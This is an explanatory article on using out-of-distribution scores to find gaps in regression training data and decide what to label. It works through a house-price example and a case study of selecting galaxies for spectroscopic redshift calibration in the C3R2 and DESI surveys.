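# Using out-of-distribution detection to find gaps in training data and choose what to label in regression models

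## Regression, training-data gaps and the labelling loop

A regression model predicts a number from input features, such as the price of a house from its floor area, the distance of a galaxy from its colours, or the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Developers fit it to training data, which consists of examples that each come with the true value of the number, called the label. Labels come from measurement, simulation or expert judgement, and they usually take far more time or money to collect than the inputs. *Feature Weighting Improves Pool-Based Sequential Active Learning for Regression* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of fracturing an oil well to get more oil out of it. Engineers can record their settings the same day, but they usually measure success by how much oil flows over the next 180 days, so each label takes half a year.

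Two fields of research are relevant to choosing which inputs to label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike a model's training data; inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution. Active learning is a loop in which an algorithm chooses samples, people or instruments label them, and developers retrain the model on the larger set. Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the two fields developed separately but rely on many of the same quantities. Developers usually use OOD detection to reject unusual inputs, while active learning may select the same inputs for labelling.

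The second use matters when the training data has a gap, which is a region of inputs that the model will receive in use but that has few or no labelled examples. An OOD score can identify such a region before anyone pays to label examples from it.

### Why a regression model always returns a number

Suppose an estate agent fits a straight line to the sale prices of five houses, with floor areas of 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 square metres. Each house sold for exactly 3,000 euros per square metre. For a house of 90 square metres, the line predicts 270,000 euros. For one of 2,000 square metres, it predicts 6 million euros, and nothing in the output shows that this house is far larger than any in the data. A neural network is a much longer formula, but it also returns a number for any input in the right format.

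In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls predictions on inputs similar to the training data interpolation and all other predictions extrapolation, which he describes as "basically guessing". In his example, a model trained on data from a sine curve between −π and π follows the curve inside that range and departs from it outside.

Gaps can also lie in the middle of a training set. The same notes give the example of a collection of cat and dog photographs with some breeds missing. Such gaps are normal when the data has more than one feature. An agent may have data on small houses in the city and large ones in the country, but none on large houses in the city. A large city house would then be new to the model, even though its size and location each appear in the training data.

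Most OOD detectors come from image classification, where the model's output offers a convenient handle. A classifier gives a probability for each class, and the best-known detector simply reads off the largest one,

$$\max_c \, p(y=c \mid x),$$

and treats a low value as suspicious. A regression model has no classes and therefore no such probabilities. *PGTuner* (2025), a framework for tuning a data structure used in similarity search, dropped this family of detectors for exactly that reason and measured distances to training samples instead.

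Detectors that work on the embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its output, also struggle with regression. Training a classifier tends to organise the embeddings around class boundaries. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) note in *MOOD* that training for regression often doesn't, and the fifteen detectors they tried on models of materials did barely better than chance. Much of the field also defines its subject by category. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as finding test samples outside the training categories. That definition doesn't fit regression, where a house of 200 square metres, for example, doesn't belong to any category. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) calls detecting out-of-distribution failures in regression an open challenge.

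Regression models lack class probabilities, but this is perhaps a smaller loss than it looks, because those probabilities are not quite the right quantity for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that they measure uncertainty about which known class to assign, rather than whether the input belongs to the training distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence.

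### Scoring an input without its label

An OOD score $s(x)$ measures how inconsistent an input $x$ is with the training data, without using the label. Higher values mean the input is less consistent, and a detector with threshold $\lambda$ flags every $x$ for which $s(x) \geq \lambda$. Some papers use the opposite sign, so it helps to check the convention before reusing a threshold. Four families of score cover most practical cases.

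The simplest is the distance to the nearest training point:

$$s(x) = \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

When an input is far from every labelled example, the model has nothing close to interpolate from. The distance to the nearest training point can identify such inputs. A common variant uses the $k$-th nearest point instead, so that one stray example cannot make an empty region look covered. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) established this variant for image classifiers, using distances between embeddings.

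Distances depend on the units of the features, so a change of units can change which samples the algorithm picks to label. Wu gives the example of a car data set in which one car's weight can be recorded as 3,504 pounds, 1,589.39 kilograms or 1.58939 tons. Weight dominates the distance when it is in pounds and hardly counts when it is in tons. To fix this, Wu fits a simple linear model to the existing labelled data and multiplies each feature by its coefficient before measuring distances. The units then cancel, and a feature with large values but little bearing on the label no longer dominates the distance.

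Mahalanobis distance takes a different reference point, the centre of the training data:

$$s(x) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training features. The formula measures how far an input lies from the centre relative to the spread of the data, so a difference of ten square metres counts for little where floor areas vary by hundreds. Because it uses a single centre, it does not detect gaps within the training data. Without the 80-square-metre house, for example, the agent's other four average 80 square metres, so a candidate of that size scores zero. A more flexible density model $p$, with the score $-\log p(x)$, could detect this gap because it gives higher scores to inputs where training data are sparse. Valdenegro-Toro calls density estimation the best possible method in theory, but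 a hard problem in its own right in practice.

Reconstruction error needs a second network, an autoencoder. An encoder $f$ squeezes the input into fewer numbers and a decoder $g$ rebuilds it:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder should reconstruct inputs unlike its training data badly, so its reconstruction error can be used as an out-of-distribution score. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses a score of this kind on arc-welding data. However, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct points far from all training data with zero error. For example, if every house in the training data has one room per 20 square metres, a linear autoencoder can encode only the floor area and calculate the number of rooms from it. It would then perfectly reconstruct a house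 of 2,000 square metres with 100 rooms, even if all the training houses were much smaller.

Committee disagreement is the spread of predictions among several models for the same task:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the average prediction of the $M$ models. The models must agree where the training data determine the answer, but can differ elsewhere. In *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Russo and colleagues (2026) train each model on its own random resample of the labelled data so that the models can differ. This is the only one of the four scores that always uses the models' predictions, which is an advantage when the concern is a wrong prediction.

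But models can agree and still be wrong. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a committee of neural networks that learns an inverse-square curve and then predicts beyond its training range. Networks of that type all extrapolate in straight lines, here in the same direction, so their predictions agree but are badly wrong. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) reports a less artificial case, in an experiment that leaves one of ten molecules, uracil, out of the training data. The other molecules contain many carbon rings, so uracil's carbon atoms resemble those in the training data, and the committee members' predictions err in the same direction. Their disagreement is therefore small even though the error is large.

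Nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so the threshold $\lambda$ is usually set on familiar ones. Sun and colleagues set it so that about 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for nearest-neighbour distances by computing the distance for each of $n$ reference samples, sorting the results in ascending order, and taking the value at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable share of false alarms. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th distance. Raonić and colleagues use a score that is lower for less familiar inputs, and set the threshold at the median minus 1.5 standard deviations over 32 training samples. With only 4 samples, the same rule flagged many more test inputs.

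All these recipes control how often the detector bothers people about ordinary data. They give no guarantee about how many strange inputs slip through.

### From score to label and back

*CAAL* (2026), a work on atmospheric regression, writes the labelling loop as two lines of set arithmetic. There is a labelled set $D$ and a pool $U$, the collection of unlabelled samples. In round $t$ an acquisition rule, the rule that ranks or selects samples for labelling, picks a batch $Q_t$ of fixed size, and then

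$$D_t = D_{t-1} \cup Q_t, \qquad U_t = U_{t-1} \setminus Q_t.$$

(In the first line each sample enters $D$ together with its new label.) In practice there is more to do:

1. Score the incoming inputs against the current training data or with the current models.
2. Rank them and take the top of the list, or take everything above a threshold.
3. Check the selected inputs for faults such as broken sensors, mixed-up units and typing errors.
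4. Label the ones that pass.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged set.
6. Test it on data that the selection did not touch, and go back to step 1.

Step 2 can select samples that are nearly identical. If the pool contains houses of 200, 201 and 202 square metres, all three score high, and an agent who labels the top three gets nearly the same label three times. The greedy rule that Wu describes avoids this. It picks the sample farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, treats it as labelled and recomputes all the distances before choosing again. Once the 202-square-metre house is picked, the other two are only 1 and 2 square metres from a labelled neighbour, so they drop down the list. Since the distances depend only on inputs, the agent can choose the whole batch before the first price comes back. A committee's scores don't change until new labels arrive and its models are retrained.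 The need for variety within a batch is one reason Schmidt and colleagues give for why a good detector is not automatically a good acquisition rule.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong too. The newly labelled samples were chosen for being unusual, so the error on them is a poor guide to the error in ordinary use. A selection rule tuned on the test labels has also, in effect, used labels that a real project would not have. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this second problem by using cross-validation within the labelled set, repeatedly training on one part and checking on the rest, to adjust their method's selection rule as it runs.

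Their final metric is less reliable because it covers the whole pool and counts every labelled sample as a perfect prediction. A selection rule can therefore improve its score just by choosing the hardest samples, whether or not the model gets better at predicting the others. Measuring error on a separate test set avoids this problem. The comparison also needs a baseline that labels the same number of samples drawn at random from the pool, because more data usually helps however it is chosen.

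So far, the candidates have come from a fixed pool. In a stream, they arrive one at a time, and the decision whether to label each one may have to come before the next arrives. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) compares this to the secretary problem, a mathematical puzzle in which an employer must accept or refuse each applicant on the spot. Ranking the candidates is enough for a pool, but a one-at-a-time stream needs a threshold or some other rule that works without seeing later candidates. A compromise is to collect a window of arrivals and label the best few.

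*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) deals with the design of a car's glass run channel, the seal in which the window slides. Candidate designs arrive one at a time, and the algorithm uses the variance of the model's predictions for each one to decide whether to run a physical simulation of it or discard it.

Data streams also change over time, and Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that this drift can alter the scale of the scores. A threshold set in January may therefore flag every point or none by June.

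### Three houses and a doubling of prices

Back to the estate agent, who now has three candidates for labelling, with floor areas of 90, 200 and 2,000 square metres.

| Candidate (m²) | Nearest training house (m²) | Nearest-point distance | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 or 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 120 | 1,880 | 3,686.4 |

Each of the five training houses differs in size from its nearest neighbour by 20 square metres, so a threshold set on them is 20 square metres. The 90-square-metre house is within the threshold, but the other two exceed it, and the 2,000-square-metre house ranks first by a wide margin.

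The 2,000 is probably a typing error for 200. The score worked as intended, because 2,000 is unlike the training data. Changing the family of score doesn't help, since the Mahalanobis column (from a mean of 80 and a variance of 1,000) gives the same order. Without step 3, the agent would waste the first labelling fee on this error and could also distort the model. If the house is actually 200 square metres and sold for 600,000 euros, adding it to the training set as 2,000 and refitting the line would lower the slope from 3,000 euros per square metre to about 190. The model would then price the 40-square-metre house at roughly 231,000 euros instead of 120,000.

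The real gap is at 200 square metres. If the agent buys a label there, a later house of 180 square metres will be 20 square metres from its nearest labelled neighbour instead of 60.

If all prices double while floor areas stay the same, every prediction is wrong by half, but none of the scores change. The model still values the 90-square-metre house at 270,000 euros, while buyers now pay 540,000. The house's nearest-point distance is still 10, and its Mahalanobis score is still 0.1. An autoencoder would reconstruct it as well as before, and the predictions of a committee trained on the old prices would be as close together as before.

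Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two situations in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes but the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. This happens, for example, when large houses come onto the market at the old price per square metre. Under concept shift, which they also call semantic shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, and the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

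An input score can detect the first but not the second, because the inputs in the second look ordinary. A few new labels for ordinary houses would reveal the doubling, but a rule that selects unusual inputs will never choose those houses. Retraining also needs care, because the five old prices are now wrong, and a model fitted to old and new sales together would predict prices somewhere in between.

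### When a label is worth buying

A high out-of-distribution score is not a sufficient reason to label an input. The input is worth labelling only if the training data covers it poorly, the model makes errors on similar inputs, such inputs are likely to come up again, and someone can obtain the label.

OOD scores indicate how well the training data cover an input, but the model can still be accurate where coverage is poor. If 3,000 euros per square metre holds for large houses too, the line is already right at 200 square metres, and a new label there will confirm the model without improving it. Raonić and colleagues plot each test sample's error against its score, which allows for unusual inputs with small errors and familiar inputs with large ones. The true error is known only after the label has been bought. Committee disagreement gives a hint beforehand, with the weaknesses described above,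 and so does a small trial batch. Pure distance rules give no hint because, as Nguyen and colleagues object, they ignore the predictive model.

Choosing the strangest inputs can conflict with choosing inputs that will recur, because the strangest input in a pool is often the only one of its kind. Wu's criteria for a good choice include that a sample should represent a large population and not be an outlier. One rule he describes applies this by sorting the pool into clusters, finding the largest cluster without any label, and labelling the sample closest to its centre. Suppose the 2,000 was correct and the agent really has a château to sell. If the agency handles one every thirty years, knowing its price will do very little to improve the next hundred valuations.

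The label also has to exist, or someone has to be able to produce it. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe an old problem with algorithms that generate their own queries instead of choosing from real samples. These algorithms can generate a shape halfway between a number and a letter, which no annotator can label. Real samples have the same problem in a milder form. A house that nobody has ever sold has a floor area but no sale price, however high its out-of-distribution score.

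## Choosing which galaxies to observe for redshift estimation

The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth, so light from more distant galaxies arrives at longer wavelengths. Astronomers call this stretch redshift and write it as $z$. For example, oxygen in a galaxy emits light at 372.7 nanometres. If that light arrives at 745.4 nanometres, twice the original wavelength, the galaxy has a redshift of 1. To find the wavelength at which the oxygen light arrives, astronomers need a spectrum, which spreads the galaxy's light out by wavelength. Recording the spectrum of a faint galaxy can take hours on one of the world's largest telescopes.

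A camera with filters is much faster. It records a galaxy's brightness in a few broad wavelength bands. The differences in brightness between bands, called colours, change with redshift as spectral features move from one band into the next. A regression model can therefore learn to estimate redshift from colours, using redshifts measured from spectra as labels.

The European space telescope Euclid will observe too many galaxies to take a spectrum of each. Its astronomers want to map dark matter from the way its gravity distorts the shapes of galaxies behind it. They will sort those galaxies into about ten redshift bins, and the mean redshift of each bin must be known to within $0.002(1+z)$, which is 0.004 at a redshift of 1. Wright, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Photometric Redshift Calibration with Self Organising Maps* that if the estimated redshifts are too low, astronomers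 will infer a denser and more clumped universe than the real one.

Existing spectra are a poor training set for redshift estimation because astronomers took them for other projects and favoured bright or unusual galaxies. The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal this problem, because it plots estimated redshifts against redshifts from spectra. It can therefore only include galaxies with spectra, which are the ones that resemble the training data.

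### Drawing a map without labels

Masters, Capak and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping the Galaxy Color-Redshift Relation*, looked for the missing galaxies with a self-organizing map. This is a flat grid of cells in which each cell stands for one typical combination of colours, and neighbouring cells stand for similar combinations. They expected Euclid galaxies to have measurements in eight bands, which give seven colours. The algorithm builds the map as follows:

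1. Give every cell a random list of seven colours.
2. Pick a galaxy at random and find the cell with the closest colours, called the best-matching cell.
3. Shift that cell's colours towards the galaxy's, and shift the colours of nearby cells by a smaller amount.
4. Repeat with another galaxy, gradually reducing the size of the shifts and the number of neighbours that move.

For a galaxy with colours $x_1$ to $x_7$ and a cell with colours $w_1$ to $w_7$, the squared distance in step 2 is

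$$\frac{1}{7}\left[\left(\frac{x_1-w_1}{\sigma_1}\right)^2+\dots+\left(\frac{x_7-w_7}{\sigma_7}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_7$ are the measurement errors of the galaxy's colours. Dividing by the error keeps a noisy colour from dominating the distance. Step 3 is

$$w \leftarrow w + a\,e^{-D^2/r^2}\,(x-w).$$

Here $x$ and $w$ are the full lists of colours of the galaxy and the cell, and $D$ is the distance on the grid between that cell and the best-matching one. The learning rate $a$ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, and the radius $r$ shrinks from 75 cells to 1.

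For example, near the end of training, $a$ might be 0.5 and $r$ might be 1. If a galaxy has a value of 1.00 for one of its colours and the best-matching cell has 0.60, the cell moves halfway, to 0.80. A neighbouring cell at 0.40 moves by $0.5 \times 0.37 \times 0.60$, to about 0.51, and a cell five places away hardly moves. At the start of training, each galaxy shifts most of the map, which is how similar colours end up side by side.

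The algorithm never uses a redshift, so it can train on every galaxy in the images. Afterwards, astronomers assign each galaxy to its best-matching cell and count two things per cell: all the galaxies, and those with a reliable spectrum. A cell with many galaxies and no spectrum is a training-data gap that the model will meet often. A distance to the nearest labelled galaxy could also find the gap, but it would not show how many other galaxies share it. (Other methods for flattening many features onto a map, such as the UMAP algorithm in the alloy case below, can serve the same purpose.)

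The map gives a second OOD score, the distance between a galaxy and its best-matching cell. A large distance means that the galaxy's colours are rare in the whole collection. The cause may be an unusual object, two overlapping galaxies or a faulty measurement. The C3R2 survey, described below, gives priority to galaxies in cells without labels but lowers the priority of those far from every cell.

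### The empty cells of 2015

Masters and colleagues trained their map on 131,609 galaxies from COSMOS, a well-studied patch of sky, chosen to resemble the galaxies Euclid would use. The map had 11,250 cells in a 75 by 150 grid. In 64 percent of them, no galaxy had a practically certain redshift. When they also accepted redshifts with at least 95 percent confidence, 51 percent of the cells still had none. COSMOS has exceptionally varied spectra, so an ordinary field would probably have left more cells without a confident redshift.

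Most of the empty cells corresponded to faint galaxies at redshifts between about 0.2 and 1.5, and about 83 percent of these were forming stars. Astronomers had passed them over because they were hard to observe and of little interest for studying how galaxies evolve. But they are common, so errors in their redshifts matter for Euclid.

How many labels would be enough? If a redshift bin consists of $c$ equally full cells, and one spectrum per cell determines each cell's mean redshift with an error of $\sigma$, the error in the mean of the whole bin is

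$$\Delta\langle z\rangle = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.05(1+z)$ and a tolerance of $0.002(1+z)$, the bin needs $(0.05/0.002)^2 = 625$ cells, and so about 600 spectra. Sorting by colour first beats random sampling only if galaxies in the same cell have more similar redshifts than galaxies in the bin as a whole.

In a more detailed simulation, all the bins together needed 10,000 to 15,000 spectra, about half of which already existed. Earlier estimates for random sampling ranged from 30,000 to 100,000. Masters and colleagues calculated that the roughly 5,000 missing spectra would take about 40 nights on the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, if astronomers skipped the 1 percent of cells that needed the longest exposures. A representative sample collected without the map would take about 100 nights. Both figures are forecasts, and the 40 nights depend on how often an observation yields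 a redshift.

### Usefulness and the chance of success

The C3R2 survey set out to fill the empty cells. *The Complete Calibration of the Color-Redshift Relation (C3R2) Survey* (Masters, Stern and colleagues, 2017) describes its first rule for prioritizing galaxies. A galaxy started with 10 points if its cell had no redshift of even moderate quality, 3 if the cell had only a moderately reliable one, and 1 if it had a secure one. These points were then multiplied by the number of galaxies in the cell. Under this rule, a galaxy in a cell with 40 galaxies and a secure redshift (40 points) outranked one in an empty cell with 3 galaxies (30 points).

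*The Complete Calibration of the Color-Redshift Relation (C3R2) Survey* (Masters, Stern and colleagues, 2019) gives a revised rule that puts less weight on crowding, because common galaxies turn up in more places on the sky and get observed more often anyway. The starting weight is 15 for a cell with no redshift and no spectrum waiting for analysis, 1 for a cell with a secure redshift, and 2, 5 or 7 for cases in between. The rule multiplies this weight by 100, 150, 200 or 250, depending on the cell's crowding quartile. It halves the result for galaxies whose colours match their cell badly, and divides it by the number of secure redshifts if the cell already has several. It also lowers the result for galaxies with missing measurements.

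| Candidate galaxy | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cell, most crowded quarter | 15 × 250 | 3,750 |
| The same, but with badly matching colours | 15 × 250 ÷ 2 | 1,875 |
| Empty cell, least crowded quarter | 15 × 100 | 1,500 |
| One secure redshift, most crowded quarter | 1 × 250 | 250 |
| Five secure redshifts, most crowded quarter | 1 × 250 ÷ 5 | 50 |

Without penalties, an empty cell now always outranks a covered one, and crowding mainly decides the order among the empty cells.

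This priority measures how useful a label would be, but not whether anyone could obtain it. The Keck spectrographs observe about 25 to 90 galaxies at once through slits in a metal mask, and every galaxy on a mask gets the same exposure time. The survey therefore used each galaxy's colours to estimate the exposure time needed for a secure redshift. For a planned exposure of one hour, it first placed galaxies that needed less than two hours on the mask, and used those that needed longer only to fill the remaining space.

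Choosing galaxies that are likely to yield a redshift can also introduce bias. In the 2019 data, nearly half of the galaxies bright enough to detect but that gave no redshift had an estimated redshift near 1.5. At about that distance, the oxygen line can fall just beyond the red end of the detector. If a cell contains galaxies on both sides of this limit, only the nearer ones get labels, and the cell's mean redshift is too low even though the map shows the cell as covered.

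To limit this, the survey recorded a reason for every failure. A galaxy that was too faint or showed no recognisable line moved up the list for a later attempt. If a slit had broken, the galaxy kept its priority, since the failure had nothing to do with the galaxy itself.

### From half the map to five-sixths

Stanford, Masters and colleagues (2021) published the third set of C3R2 redshifts in *Euclid Preparation*. The table compares the three releases. Its last column gives the share of cells with at least one secure redshift from any survey, starting from about 49 percent in 2015.

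| Release | New redshifts | Running total | Targets that gave a secure redshift | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,283 | 1,283 | 70% | about 55% |
| 2019 | 3,171 | 4,454 | 64% | about 76% |
| 2021 | 676 | 5,130 | 31% | 84% |

The last column doesn't reflect C3R2's work alone. By 2019 its own spectra covered just over 35 percent of the cells, including some that other surveys had also covered. Between the first two releases, the astronomers also rebuilt the map with an extra band and added spectra from other fields.

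The cells covered by 2021 contained 91 percent of the galaxies, because most of the uncovered cells held few galaxies. For the redshifts that Euclid needs, between 0.2 and 2.6, coverage is 91 percent of the colour space according to the abstract, while it is 88 percent of the cells and just over 92 percent of the galaxies according to the main text.

The falling success rate shows how hard the last labels are to get. Bad weather explains part of the decline, but even under good conditions only 38 percent of the targets in the third release gave a secure redshift. One spectrograph succeeded with 61 of 413 targets, mostly distant galaxies that often have no bright lines. Stanford and colleagues concluded that they had to revise the predicted exposure times for such galaxies. The 2015 forecast of 40 nights was optimistic in this respect. The second and third releases alone used about 42 nights,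 many of them partly or wholly lost to weather, and the map still had gaps.

High coverage also doesn't show that a model is accurate. Masters and colleagues tested the map in 2019 by predicting each galaxy's redshift from its cell, and found a mean error of −0.2 percent after removing outliers. But the predictions came from earlier estimates based on images, often in more bands than Euclid has, and used none of the new spectra. The result therefore supports the assumption that colours determine redshift well, but doesn't measure how much the new labels improved a model.

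The labels also needed checking. In the third release, 80 supposedly secure redshifts differed from the map's prediction by more than 15 percent. The astronomers rechecked the spectra and changed 41 of them. Most of these 41 redshifts rested on a single line, and identifying it as a different element or transition brought the redshift into agreement with the map. The astronomers looked for a second line to confirm the change but generally found none. These labels now depend partly on the predictions they are meant to test, so they make the map look more accurate than an independent check would.

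### Cheap labels from spare fibres

A second project took almost the opposite approach and ignored whether a cell already had spectra. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has 5,000 optical fibres, and small robots point each one at a different galaxy. McCullough, Gruen and colleagues (2024), in *DESI Complete Calibration of the Color-Redshift Relation (DC3R2)*, combined spectra from fibres that the main survey left free with spectra of the main survey's own galaxies in the same area. They chose galaxies bright enough for short exposures and at redshifts below about 1.6. Apart from two dedicated pointings, they had little control over which of these galaxies the fibres reached.

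The result was about 230,000 labelled galaxies covering 56 percent of the map. That is roughly 37 galaxies per covered cell, while C3R2 reached more than a third of the map with only a few thousand spectra. The comparison is unfair because most of the DESI spectra were by-products of another survey and required almost nothing extra from the project. Over 93 percent of the project's own targets gave a secure redshift, compared with 31 percent in the last C3R2 release. However, more spare fibres would not fill cells whose galaxies are too faint or too distant for the instrument.

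Testing one of the method's assumptions requires more than one label per cell. Galaxies with spectra tend to be bright, so the method assumes that fainter galaxies of the same colour have the same redshift. In 2019, Masters and colleagues compared pairs of galaxies within the same cells and found that the relative redshift changed by 0.003 for each magnitude of brightness (a factor of about 2.5). This is small, but larger than Euclid's tolerance of 0.002.

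McCullough and colleagues repeated the test with their larger sample and found that image noise accounted for most of the apparent effect. Noise changes a galaxy's measured colours and can put it in the wrong cell, where its label represents galaxies it doesn't resemble. They concluded that future surveys need carefully chosen fields with deeper images, and simulations of this effect.

### Training the map on labelled galaxies only

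C3R2 trained its maps on all galaxies, with or without spectra, whereas Wright and colleagues trained a map only on 25,373 labelled galaxies from five collections of spectra. They then placed galaxies from KV450, which covers 341 square degrees of sky in nine bands, on that map. Each galaxy was weighted by how well its shape was measured. About 8 percent of the map's cells had no spectrum, but these held only 0.5 percent of the survey's total weight, so coverage looks almost complete.

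A map trained only on labelled galaxies can miss gaps in the labelled data, because its cells settle where the training examples are and a region without labelled galaxies may get none. An unlabelled galaxy from that region still has a best-matching cell, which probably contains labelled galaxies, so it counts as covered. In the estate agent's case, a map trained on the five sold houses would put a house of 200 square metres in the same cell as the one of 120. A map trained on all houses on the market could give the large ones their own cell, and the gap would be visible because that cell would contain no sold houses.

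In the KV450 results, the share of covered cells fell from 91.9 to 73.4 percent when Wright and colleagues removed the spectra of one survey, DEEP2. So the map can show a large gap, but in this case the DEEP2 galaxies had helped to train it. If DEEP2 had never taken place, the map might have had far fewer cells in that region to count as empty.

Their simulations are more informative because the true redshifts are known. In these, sharing a group of cells with a labelled galaxy did not guarantee that the label was suitable. With noisy images and realistically incomplete spectra, the mean redshift of one bin was off by 0.023, even though every remaining galaxy shared a group of cells with a labelled one. With equally noisy images but perfectly representative spectra, the largest error was 0.006.

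A further check compared the average redshifts of labelled and unlabelled galaxies within each group of cells, using redshifts estimated from the images, and discarded groups where the averages differed by more than 0.02. Combined with a milder filter, this check reduced the largest error to 0.009 but removed between 14 and 26 percent of the effective number of galaxies in each bin. A similar check could also catch some of the galaxies that the objection is about, but the simulation stopped at a redshift of 1.4, so it didn't include the distant galaxies for which spectra are scarcest.

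Training the map on unlabelled galaxies needs no extra telescope time, so it is the safer choice for finding gaps. If the map has to be trained on labelled data, each galaxy's distance to its best-matching cell is also worth checking.

### Leaving galaxies out

Wright and colleagues removed the uncovered galaxies rather than trying to label them, and called the rest the "gold sample". Roster, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid*, apply the same idea to simulated Euclid data. They place labelled and unlabelled galaxies on the map and reject every cell that doesn't contain both kinds.

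Leaving out some galaxies works for Euclid because its astronomers need a large sample of background galaxies with a known average redshift, and can do without any particular galaxy. An estate agent can also decline to value a château, but a hospital that needs a prediction for every patient can't leave anyone out. Even for Euclid, the choice of which galaxies to leave out must not distort the measurement, as Masters and colleagues warned in 2015.

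They also simulated the choice between dropping cells and labelling them. Their candidates were the 5 percent of cells in each bin with the most uncertain redshifts, which are not quite the same as cells without labels.

| Strategy | Spectra needed | Bins within Euclid's tolerance | Galaxies lost per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spectrum in every cell | 10,739 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Drop the most uncertain 5% of cells | 10,207 | 6 of 10 | 2.1 to 4.6% |
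| Take three spectra in each of those cells | 11,793 | 5 of 10 | none |

Dropping the cells required fewer labels and worked slightly better than labelling them more heavily. However, the simulation took its redshift uncertainties from a model, and the real ones may differ.

Good labels still matter after uncovered cells are removed. In simulations by Roster and colleagues, eight of the ten bins met Euclid's requirement with an idealised set of spectra, but at most six did when the spectra resembled those of C3R2. The way they formed the bins mattered even more. Eight bins met the requirement when they sorted galaxies by their individual redshift estimates, but none did when they sorted whole cells by the mean redshift of their spectra. They expect the remaining errors to have a modest effect on Euclid's main results, mostly below 0.3 standard deviations in the more realistic case.

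### How many future inputs fall in thin cells

Whether to label, drop or ignore a gap depends on how much of the future data will fall into it. For example, a small map might contain 12 cells, with 20 labelled galaxies drawn at random and 200 unlabelled ones. Each entry gives the labelled count, then the unlabelled count.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 / 44 | 4 / 34 | 2 / 18 | 1 / 8 |
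| **2** | 3 / 26 | 2 / 16 | 1 / 7 | 0 / 16 |
| **3** | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 8 |

Three of the 12 cells in the map contain no labelled galaxies. They contain 36 of the 200 unlabelled galaxies, so about 18 percent of future galaxies should fall into them. The next label should go to cell D2, which has the most galaxies of the three.

Good-Turing estimation, a method from the 1950s, can estimate this share without the unlabelled galaxies. It divides the number of cells with exactly one labelled galaxy, $f_1$, by the number of labelled galaxies, $n$. Here four cells have a single labelled galaxy, so the estimate is $4/20$, or 20 percent. The method works because any of those four galaxies, if drawn last, would have landed in a cell with no labelled galaxies. That is true of four galaxies out of 20, so the next galaxy drawn should land in such a cell about 20 percent of the time.

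Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend this from empty cells to thinly covered ones. Their blind-spot mass is the total probability of all cells with fewer than $\tau$ labelled examples:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that a future input falls in cell $x$, $N_n(x)$ is the number of labelled examples in that cell, and the last factor is 1 for thin cells and 0 for the others. In the example, 62 of the 200 unlabelled galaxies, or 31 percent, fall in thin cells when $\tau = 2$. A weighted version gives more weight to more important cells, similar to how the KV450 figure of 0.5 percent weights galaxies by the quality of their shape measurements.

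Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, but not on regression. In both datasets, about 95 percent of the probability lay in cells with fewer than five examples. To calculate this, they set $P(x)$ to each cell's share of the sample instead of using the Good-Turing formula. This gives every empty cell a probability of zero, so in the small map the blind-spot mass for $\tau = 1$ would be zero even though three cells have no label.

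Another weakness of the Good-Turing estimate is that it assumes the labelled examples are a random sample of future inputs, which is not true in active learning. Suppose astronomers label one galaxy in each of the three empty cells. The true share of galaxies in empty cells falls to zero, but seven cells now have exactly one label, so the estimate rises from 20 percent to $7/23$, or 30 percent. After targeted labelling, astronomers have to estimate the share from a fresh random sample or from the unlabelled pool, as in the C3R2 figure of 91 percent of galaxies in covered cells.

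All these shares also depend on how finely the inputs are divided. In one of the sensor data sets, splitting 14 types of activity into 78 more specific states increased the blind-spot mass, although the data stayed the same. In galaxy maps, measurement errors in the colours limit how small the cells can usefully be. Masters and colleagues made their cells about as wide as those errors, because smaller cells would mostly have separated galaxies by noise.

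## Deciding when an atomic simulation needs a new quantum calculation

Astronomers have images of all of Euclid's galaxies before they decide which ones to observe, but a simulation of moving atoms generates its inputs as it runs. Each input depends on the model's earlier predictions, so one bad prediction can send the simulation into a region without any training data.

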